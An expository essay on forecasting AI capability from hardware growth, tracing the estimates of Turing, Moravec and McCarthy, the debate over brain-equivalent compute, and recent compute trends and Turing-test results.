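# Predicting AI capability from hardware before a working system exists

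## What a hardware forecast of AI has to assume

A hardware forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) predicts what AI will be able to do, or when, mainly from the growth of computing hardware. The mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1950. Roboticists made others later in the century, usually by comparing computers with brains, and the newest ones start from the amount of computation that companies use to train large AI models. Computers have improved so steadily, for so long, that an engineer can say with some confidence how fast a machine of a given price will be in ten years. Nobody has a comparable record for the ideas that go into AI. Hardware forecasts therefore depend on whether knowing how fast and how large computers will be in a given year is enough to predict what AI will be able to do then.

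### Speed, memory and compute

Older forecasts give speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a persistent hardware forecaster, rated Apple's original 1984 Macintosh at half a MIPS in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Memory is the amount of data a machine can hold ready for use, usually measured in bytes, each about one letter of text. The same Macintosh had an eighth of a megabyte, enough for a novella. Moravec observed that speed and memory tend to grow together, at about one megabyte per MIPS, because buyers keep weighing whether their next dollar is better spent on speed or on memory.

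MIPS is a crude unit. Anders Sandberg objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that a computer's MIPS rating depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design. Moravec answered that the benchmark suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. Both men were estimating to the nearest power of ten, so the objection has little effect on their estimates.

Newer forecasts measure computation in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A person takes about eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pencil and paper, a rate of roughly 0.002 FLOP/s.

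Forecasters also use the word "compute" for two different things. Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs to run. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, so its running compute was roughly 115 MIPS. Its training compute was all the operations used to learn from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec expected robots to work the same way, with large computers at the factory doing the learning and modest processors running the copies.

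Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training the language model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the most of any training run known by mid-2026. The 1984 Macintosh would have needed about 30 trillion years to do that many, even if it could have done one FLOP with every instruction.

### Three quantities, of which one is easy to graph

Any hardware forecast combines three quantities, whether or not the forecaster writes them all down. There is the hardware available at each date, $H(t)$. There is the state of knowledge about how to build AI, $K(t)$. And there is the hardware requirement $R(K)$, the least hardware with which someone could build the capability given that knowledge. The capability becomes possible at the first date when

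$$H(t) \geq R(K(t)).$$

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, stated nearly the same structure as an argument against such forecasts.

The computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls as people learn more about how to build AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of compute to train. gpt-oss-20b scores substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. A forecaster who compares improving hardware with a fixed requirement for intelligence is therefore also assuming a particular state of knowledge, and the forecast depends on people having reached that state by the time the hardware meets the requirement.

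Available hardware is easy to estimate because manufacturers sell it with a specification and a price. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of the units sold by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was uneven, at 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. Real programs also get less than the peak performance on the specification sheet. These are ordinary measurement problems, and a statistician can estimate the error from most of them.

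The forecaster has to choose whose hardware to plot. Moravec thought in 1998 that the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match a human mind within a decade, and that home computers would be powerful enough before 2030. The choice between them moves the forecast by about twenty years. The hardware available to AI researchers followed a different curve from both. By his account, it stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

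Knowledge has no unit of measurement, so researchers usually infer it. They measure how much AI capability rose, subtract the part that extra training compute would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after they have accounted for labour and capital. Any error in the other terms therefore becomes an error in the estimate. Epoch AI's survey found published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. "Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by such an estimate, so it has the same uncertainty.

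Progress may not follow a single curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained language models of two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, an older design, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore depended on how much compute was available, and the measured rate of progress depended on which older design served as the baseline. Progress also depends on knowing what to train on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, at a fairly small scale (up to 10^19 FLOP). They found that better data had cut the compute needed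 by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7, though they suspect that the data gains would matter less in larger models.

All of these methods compare existing systems. When no system has a capability yet, there is no performance to subtract from.

The hardware requirement is even harder to estimate, because nobody observes it directly. A working system gives an upper bound, since its hardware was enough, but the minimum remains unknown. Later builders often need far less. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, performance at the frontier of AI becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. A failed attempt is even less informative, because the failure can look the same whether the machine was too small or the program was wrong.

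### Sufficient hardware, arrival, and the return on more hardware

A forecaster with a hardware curve can make three different claims: that hardware will be sufficient for some capability by a certain date, that the capability will arrive by that date, and that more hardware will bring more capability by a known amount. People often conflate these claims, and Moravec's 1998 paper contains all of them. He predicted that cheap machines would have sufficient hardware to match the human brain in the 2020s. He wrote that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He also compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, and predicted that it would cover the highest peaks within another half century. His dates for sufficient hardware and for the last peaks are some decades apart. The premise connecting them, which he stated more bluntly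 in *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same year, is that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

One can accept sufficiency but reject that premise. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were already enough for human-level AI and that the field was missing theoretical breakthroughs. In the notation above, McCarthy thought $R$ was effectively infinite given what was known then, and would drop below what existing machines could provide once the breakthroughs came. A graph of hardware does not help predict when such breakthroughs will come.

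A hardware forecast of AI also has to assume that someone will do the work of building it and pay for it. Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. In the commentary on Moravec's paper, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and cited a Japanese project that had advertised its machines' logical inferences per second but produced little.

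The claim about the return on more hardware assumes less than the others in one respect, since it needs no figure for human-level intelligence, but it does need evidence that hardware is what limits a system. The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec on this point. Moravec's examples of progress that tracked machine speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they looked limited by processing speed. These researchers had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, and those fields might not follow the same curve. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given a vast amount of computing overnight, but he maintained that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998. That seems a fair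 position to test against events, though it depends on those conditions and may fail when they change.

Even a well-measured return on compute predicts only part of a model's capability. Researchers can now forecast a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, and from this how strong the model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of them advanced the frontier of capability. Grok 4, an earlier model, took at least five times as much, so ranking these models by training compute would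 put them in the wrong order.

### What an error costs in years

Suppose that available hardware doubles every $d$ years, and that a forecaster puts the requirement at $R$ when it is really $fR$. Hardware then has to double another $\log_2 f$ times before it is enough, so the date moves by

$$\Delta t = d \times \log_2 f.$$

The size of the requirement and the speed of today's machines both drop out. A thousandfold error is worth almost exactly ten doublings.

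| Requirement too low by a factor of | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The three doubling times are Moravec's figures for computers in the late 1990s, in the 1980s and after the war, respectively. In his exchange with Hanson, he used the same arithmetic to estimate that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the remaining 1 percent would multiply the computing power of each laboratory that received it by a hundred and gain about seven years.

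This is the best argument that hardware forecasters have, because they can misjudge the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand and still miss the date by only a decade or two. The size of the miss depends on the doubling time $d$, and current values differ widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for chip performance per dollar, 9 months for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and 5.2 months for the training compute of frontier language models. A thousandfold error moves the date by about 17 years at the first rate and by little more than 4 at the last. But the formula holds only while the trend continues, and training compute has grown so fast partly because spending on each model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for the 4 years or so needed to absorb a thousandfold error, a single training run would cost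 about 200 times what it costs now.

Steady progress in knowledge makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the estimated hardware requirement. If the requirement halves every $h$ years while hardware doubles every $d$ years, the gap closes at the combined rate, and a shorter time $d'$ replaces $d$ in the formula, where $1/d' = 1/d + 1/h$. With both at two years, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast date by ten years instead of twenty.

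The formula does not account for every error. A forecaster who has the requirement exactly right and expects seventeen more doublings at one a year will still be seventeen years early if each doubling takes two years. The formula also converts a factor into years without limiting how large the factor can be, and if McCarthy was right that breakthroughs were missing, no finite factor describes the mistake.

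### Before a working system exists

The factor might be larger or smaller depending on what evidence the forecaster has, which varies widely before a working system exists. If there is no system of the kind at all, the forecaster has nothing to run or measure and has to estimate the requirement from an analogy, such as the size of a brain.

If a weak system of the right kind exists, researchers can build it at several sizes, measure how its performance changes with hardware, and extrapolate the trend. They still have to assume that the trend continues and that they know which point on it corresponds to the capability they care about.

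A nearly complete system may also exist that does the task, but too slowly or at too high a price. In 1998, Moravec described vision programs that could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin but took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. He concluded that 10,000 MIPS would be enough for practical use. At a thousand times the speed, the same programs would take less than four seconds.

How well hardware predicts future AI may differ between these situations, and forecasters can't always tell at the time which one they are in. The first full chess program, which ran on an IBM machine in 1958, played very badly, and its programmers could not be sure whether they had built a poor version of a champion or a dead end.

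## 1950 to 1976: Turing's memory estimate, and Moravec against McCarthy

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated how much hardware a machine would need to hold a conversation. No machine could yet do so, even badly, so he had no working system to measure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, called the Turing test, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the person.

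Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

### Turing's billion bits

The Manchester computer Turing was using held about 165,000 binary digits, or bits, and he thought $10^7$ was practicable with the techniques of the day. Reaching $10^9$ bits in fifty years meant a 6,000-fold increase over the Manchester machine, or one doubling every four years, which was a cautious hardware forecast.

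Turing based his estimate on the brain's storage capacity, which was thought to be between $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$ bits. He leaned towards the low end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it. He thought most of the rest held visual impressions, which a player of a typed game doesn't need. He would therefore be surprised if the game took more than $10^9$ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $2 \times 10^9$ bits.

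Turing had no measurement to support either step. For his estimate to hold, a tenth of the brain's memory has to be enough for conversation if the brain holds $10^{10}$ bits, and a millionth if it holds $10^{15}$. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

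Turing was even less concerned about speed than about memory, and thought that machines probably didn't need to get any faster. The parts of a 1950 computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he expected this margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. But this compares one part with one cell, and a brain has billions of cells working at once, while the computers Turing described carry out their instructions one after another.

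That left the programming, which he considered the main problem. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people at that pace might finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working some 330 days a year, they would produce about $10^9$ digits, enough to fill the store if these are binary digits. His labour estimate is therefore his memory estimate converted into working time, and it shares any error in the memory estimate.

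### The figure against a machine that passed

A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as an ordinary home computer had in 2000. Computers had that much memory about when Turing predicted, but programs that could play the imitation game well took another quarter of a century.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a service that recruits research participants online. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Others received only an instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test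 that they were human, plus some background on the game and recent news. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| AI system | Interrogators who took it for the person | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
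| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's 70 percent threshold is easier to meet than it looks. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was part of his prediction about the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing only when interrogators do no better than chance. LLaMa and GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to achieve that, but even without one, interrogators identified them correctly less than 70 percent of the time. ELIZA missed the 70 percent threshold by seven points overall, and by less than three among the Prolific participants, though its rules would fit in a tiny part of $10^9$ bits. The interrogators mostly made small talk, and they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. The amount of memory needed to play the game depends a good deal on how hard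 the interrogator tries.

Passing at the level of chance is a better test of Turing's figure. LLaMa is the better model to use because Meta has published its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes, interrogators again chose LLaMa over the person 56 percent of the time. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they occupy about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, or 6,500 times what Turing thought would be enough.

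An error of that size equals between twelve and thirteen doublings. If memory doubles every two years, it moves the date by about 25 years, which is almost exactly how late the forecast was. The agreement is probably luck, because we know from Llama only that $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits are enough, and the minimum may be far lower. Engineers can often store parameters in 4 bits with little loss. The model also handles at least eight languages, writes code and solves mathematical problems, none of which an ordinary person needs to do to seem human. Such knowledge can even be a handicap, because interrogators who picked a witness as human for not knowing something were right more often than most. On the other hand, $10^9$ bits would hold only about 62 million parameters at 16 bits each, less than one percent of the smallest Llama 3 model. Turing's figure was probably too low, perhaps by a factor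 of ten or perhaps a thousand, but nobody has looked for the smallest model that passes.

His view of speed was much less accurate. A model of LLaMa's design does about two operations per parameter to produce each token (a word or part of one), which comes to roughly $8 \times 10^{11}$ operations. At a thousand operations a second, about the speed of the Manchester computer, each token would take 25 years.

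Sixty programmers would also have been too few, since at Turing's rate of work, writing out LLaMa's parameters would occupy about 390,000 people for fifty years. Turing wanted a quicker method, and he suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so would be fairly easy to program. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing had already taught a few things to a simple machine of this kind with rewards and punishments. He noted that these signals carry very little information, so the teacher would also need another channel, such as a language.

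Meta's method is much closer to Turing's child machine than to his sixty programmers. Its engineers wrote a comparatively short program and let it adjust the 405 billion parameters by predicting text. Turing had assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. But LLaMa was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 250,000 sets of the *Britannica* at four letters to a token, using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Turing estimated memory, speed and labour, but not the computation needed for learning, which turned out to be by far the largest number.

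### Moravec's millionfold gap

In 1976 Hans Moravec was at Stanford, trying to write a program that could steer a vehicle using a television camera. He had come to think that his computer was about a million times too slow. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) derives that figure in two ways, first from vision and then from the whole brain.

For vision, he began with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. Early layers of nerve cells apply simple operations to such a picture, for example picking out edges or detecting motion. Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that applies one such operation, and inferred that the brain applies about a thousand operations to each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second. Human vision therefore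 carries out

$$10^6 \text{ points} \times 10^3 \text{ operations} \times 10 \text{ pictures per second} = 10^{10}$$

operations on single points every second.

His computer was a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. He considered one simple operation, subtracting from each point the average of its surroundings. Even in carefully hand-written code, the machine took at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is a sixteenth of a million. A full million points would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 could thus manage $10^6/160$, or 6,250, point operations a second, and

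$$\frac{10^{10}}{6{,}250} = 1.6 \text{ million}.$$

Moravec then reduced his estimate for human vision by a factor of ten, because a program may not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

The figure of a thousand operations is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. He assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and he got the number by dividing one thickness by another. His estimates from 1988 onwards relied on the retina more directly.

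For the whole brain he used information theory. If a system can move to any of $N$ equally likely states in a time $t$, he defined its computing power as $\log_2 N / t$, in bits per second. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out any of $2^5$ instructions, using any of $2^4$ registers and any of $2^{18}$ memory locations, which gives 27 million bits per second. He lowered this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't and can change about once a millisecond, which gives $4 \times 10^{13}$ bits per second.

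Turing had compared one component with one nerve cell and found the component a thousand times faster. Moravec counted all the brain's nerve cells and found the computer "about a million times" less powerful. His figures give a ratio of between 1.5 and 4.7 million, depending on whether one uses the corrected power of the PDP-10, but the difference hardly matters in such a rough estimate. His assumptions, which he called "not unassailable", matter more.

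Moravec also saw that the number of PDP-10s needed to match the brain depended on how people used them. Programs in interpreted Lisp, which AI researchers favoured because it was easy to write, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as hand-written machine code. Far fewer would be needed if engineers could rewire the components for the task. The 100,000 switching devices in one processor could then deliver up to $10^{12}$ bits per second, so the components of about 40 processors would match the brain. The number of machines therefore ranged from about 40 to perhaps 100 million. Nobody knew how to do the rewiring, and Moravec reasonably based his forecast on ordinary programming, but by his own estimates the hardware requirement depended heavily on knowing how to use the hardware.

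Moravec based the date on falling prices. The cost of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected a faster fall, a hundredfold in the next five years as cheap processors found a mass market and then tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 would already buy a small machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, if bought in quantity. A million dollars would buy a thousand of them in 1976 and the equivalent of a million in 1986, "putting human equivalence within reach". A thousandfold fall in prices and the purchase of a thousand machines' worth of computing would together close the millionfold gap. At the old rate, the same money would have bought the equivalent of 100,000 machines in 1986, enough for vision by his estimate but a tenth of what he wanted for the whole brain.

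Prices fell more slowly than Moravec forecast. His forecast implied that a machine comparable to the PDP-10 would cost a few dollars by 1984. Apple's Macintosh, released that year, sold for about $2,500 and had about half the PDP-10's speed, using Moravec's round figure of a million instructions a second for the PDP-10. Much of the Macintosh's price covered things other than computing, but a PDP-10 was clearly not going to cost one dollar by 1986. By 1998, Moravec had moved his date for cheap machines matching the brain to the 2020s.

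A million small machines also aren't equivalent to one machine a million times faster, and Moravec spent much of the essay on how to connect them. He adapted a sorting network so that every processor could send a message to any other at each step, at a cost per processor that grew only slowly with their number. He called the software for it "only partly baked".

Samuel Albanie, in an essay excerpted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), reads Moravec as saying that intelligence is a matter of processing power. Moravec did say something close to that, but he gave two arguments for the importance of computing power, and only the first concerns what a finished machine needs. He noted that octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligent behaviour largely independently, and inferred that intelligence might not be so hard to design. In his second argument, he said he thought slow machines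 led researchers to spend their time looking for methods that needed little computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With faster machines they could try competing methods and learn from the results, much as aeroplane builders learned from early machines that flew badly. He complained that many leading figures in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws to discover first and machines to build afterwards.

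### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, whom Moravec had thanked for help with the essay, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which is barely a page long, he begins by doubting the essay's conclusions.

McCarthy thought the difficulty lay in the programs. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on machines a billion times as powerful, which is a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. McCarthy also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and "perhaps" human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough.

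He then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, since a task can be possible on a small machine and still be much easier to work out on a large one. But it is a large concession, because a forecaster wants to know which path people will actually take, and people will presumably take a short one if they can find it.

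McCarthy was less persuasive about biology. He objected that one can't argue for neural networks from the fact that animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. The logic is sound, but he suspected that he might have misread the passage, and he had. Moravec was explaining why animals evolved nerves when they already had hormones. McCarthy also remarked that organisms seem to have stayed very simple for most of the two billion years of evolution. Moravec had cited the two billion years as a short time in which to produce a technological civilisation. If organisms were simple for most of that time, the later steps to intelligence took less time than Moravec implied, which if anything helps his case.

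Moravec wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the slowness of machines kept people from using them. A brute-force solution replaces insight with a very large amount of computation. McCarthy called Moravec's claim "simply false" and proposed a way to check it for vision.

### A slow run of 160,000 seconds

A computer gives the same answer whether it runs a program quickly or slowly. If a vision program lacks only speed, it should still interpret images correctly on a slow machine, given enough time.

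McCarthy used Moravec's own numbers to calculate how long a computer would take to process one picture. The PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points. Full human vision applies a thousand such operations, so one picture should take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. On the KL-10, a newer model five times as fast, it should take 32,000 seconds, a little under nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his own project, and McCarthy concluded that the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable". Moravec also allowed a tenfold saving for skipping unnecessary operations, which would cut the KL-10's time to less than an hour, and McCarthy thought the saving should be larger.

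Nobody gave the demonstration, because nobody knew enough to write the program, not because it would take nine hours to run. Writing it required a list of the thousand operations and the order in which to apply them. Moravec could name a few from the first layers of the visual system, but had no list of the rest. He had calculated how long a program of a certain size would take to run without knowing what most of it should contain. McCarthy's test seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that brute-force solutions were already known.

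It is weaker as an argument that speed didn't matter, partly because it leaves out memory. Moravec's estimate of 160 seconds came with the proviso "if storage constraints permitted it", and a PDP-10 held only 9.4 million bits. A million-point picture at 8 bits a point would fill most of that, leaving little room for intermediate results. The machine could keep those on disk, which Moravec said ran at 6.4 million bits a second. Reading one picture and writing another would take about two and a half seconds, compared with 160 for the operation itself. So memory would not have stopped the slow run if vision consists of simple operations applied one after another, but it might have if recognising things also takes a large store of knowledge about them. Moravec thought a machine equivalent to the human nervous system might want a trillion bits of bulk storage, and reading through those once at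 the disk's speed would take another 43 hours.

Repeated experiments are a more serious omission. The revised version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), is dated July 1976 and was updated in 1978. It adds an account of Moravec's own work. His program needed several minutes for each picture from the vehicle's camera, and he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped, which took hours. Many ideas that he thought would improve the program would also slow it down by a factor of 10 or 100. Each trial would then take days or weeks, so he couldn't reasonably try them.

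The same arithmetic applies to McCarthy's slow run. Suppose a researcher needs thirty pictures to judge each version of a vision program. At 160,000 seconds a picture, one version takes 56 days and a hundred versions take fifteen years. The KL-10 would shorten this to three years, but only if the researcher had the machine to himself, and Moravec estimated that sharing a computer cut each user's power by a factor of ten. A single slow run is practical for someone who already has the right program, but finding that program by trial and error would take too long.

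This is a good reason to think that faster hardware speeds up the growth of knowledge, and it fits McCarthy's remark about the shortest path. But it doesn't support the sentence about brute force, which Moravec kept in the revised version, because researchers who already knew the solutions would not have needed a hundred trials.

Moravec and McCarthy both assumed that people would write the vision program, so they considered only the compute needed to run it, not the compute needed for learning. For a language model such as LLaMa, learning takes far more compute than producing a sentence. At a million operations a second, Moravec's round figure for a PDP-10, a machine with enough memory would need about nine days to produce one token of LLaMa's output and a few months to produce a short sentence. McCarthy had this kind of slow run in mind. Training LLaMa at the same speed would take more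 than a trillion years, so a slow machine could in principle have demonstrated a finished language model but could not have been used to train it.

### McCarthy in 2007

Three decades later, McCarthy had hardly changed his mind. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, written for general readers, McCarthy (2007) said that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were needed, "and therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved." Some people thought that much faster computers were needed as well. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier, in the time of the PDP-10, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

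Inferring from missing ideas that the date is unpredictable requires assuming that nothing measurable affects when the ideas come. McCarthy's 1976 concession counts against that assumption. If the shortest path runs through faster machines, then hardware has some effect on the timing, although the connection may be far too loose to predict a year.

McCarthy also assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. He wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities matched the mental mechanisms their designers understood well enough to program. When a computer needed a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, he took this as proof that its designers lacked understanding. Turing, by contrast, had expected in 1950 that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine.

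McCarthy expected a child machine to work eventually, but he noted that the programs of 2007 didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Seventeen years later, Meta trained Llama 3 almost entirely on text. McCarthy was right that something was missing, since researchers had needed new ideas, including the Transformer design of 2017. They had also needed far more computation than any machine of the 1970s could have supplied. Nobody knows whether a PDP-10 could have done the same with a better program, because the only way to show that it could is to write the program.

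## 1988 to 2008: measuring the brain in MIPS and dating its match

In 1986 McCarthy read the manuscript of Moravec's first book, *Mind Children* (1988). In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, he called its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" and asked for more frankness about its wishful thinking. He was right about the extrapolations, and over the next twenty years several forecasters predicted the price of computing fairly well. But they disagreed about how much computing a brain does, and by 2008 their estimates differed by a factor of more than a trillion.

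### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec's 1976 estimate depended on a guess about how many operations the visual cortex applies to a picture. For *Mind Children*, he started instead from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. Moravec could therefore estimate how many instructions a computer needs to do the retina's job, and use that figure to estimate the computing power equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue.

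In the version he published in 1998, Moravec counted the retina's outputs. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. A computer that matches it therefore needs

$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ images per second} = 10^9$$

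instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, matching all of it takes

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 100 \text{ million MIPS},$$

or $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

The retina figure is fairly solid, because anyone who doubted the hundred instructions could write an edge detector and count them. The extrapolation from the retina to the brain is much weaker. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges", though he thought the performance of the chess computer Deep Blue supported it.

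Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second. That is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. But in *ripples and puddles*, Moravec explained that his estimate assumed programs that do the job of a few hundred neurons at a time, as an edge detector does. He wrote that the requirement would rise, "maybe a lot", if the computer had to represent every neuron. That approach would rule out clever shortcuts, but it wouldn't depend on anyone finding them.

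Writing Moravec's efficient programs requires knowing what each group of neurons computes. Researchers knew this for the retina and little else. His 100 million MIPS is therefore the computing power people would need if they understood the whole brain as well as roboticists understood edge detection in the 1980s, and nobody in 1998 was close to that level of understanding.

### Sandberg's objections

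Sandberg thought estimates of the brain's capacity were fairly robust, but he doubted that the retina was a good sample of the brain. Evolution has highly optimised the retina, and its structure is much the same throughout. It also has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may hold much more computing power.

Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had programs to compare it with. He couldn't tell whether using the retina made his figure for the brain too high or too low. It could be too high, because vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that the retina may have evolved to be unusually tightly packed. But it could be too low, because tissue elsewhere in the brain doesn't have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

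Sandberg's objection to MIPS as a unit was strongest for very different systems, such as a brain and a computer. Moravec's answer about benchmarks applies only to computers. His better answer, later in the same reply, was that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The retina method counts the instructions a computer needs to produce roughly the same output as the retina, without assigning a MIPS rating to a nerve cell.

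Sandberg then argued that Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons, not volumes. The brain has $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ neurons and the retina has $10^8$, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so by Sandberg's figures Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS was one or two orders of magnitude too large. Sandberg concluded that it might be too small by that amount, but perhaps he wrote "small" when he meant "large".

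Moravec didn't point this out. He defended volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so it should maximise computing per cubic centimetre rather than per cell.

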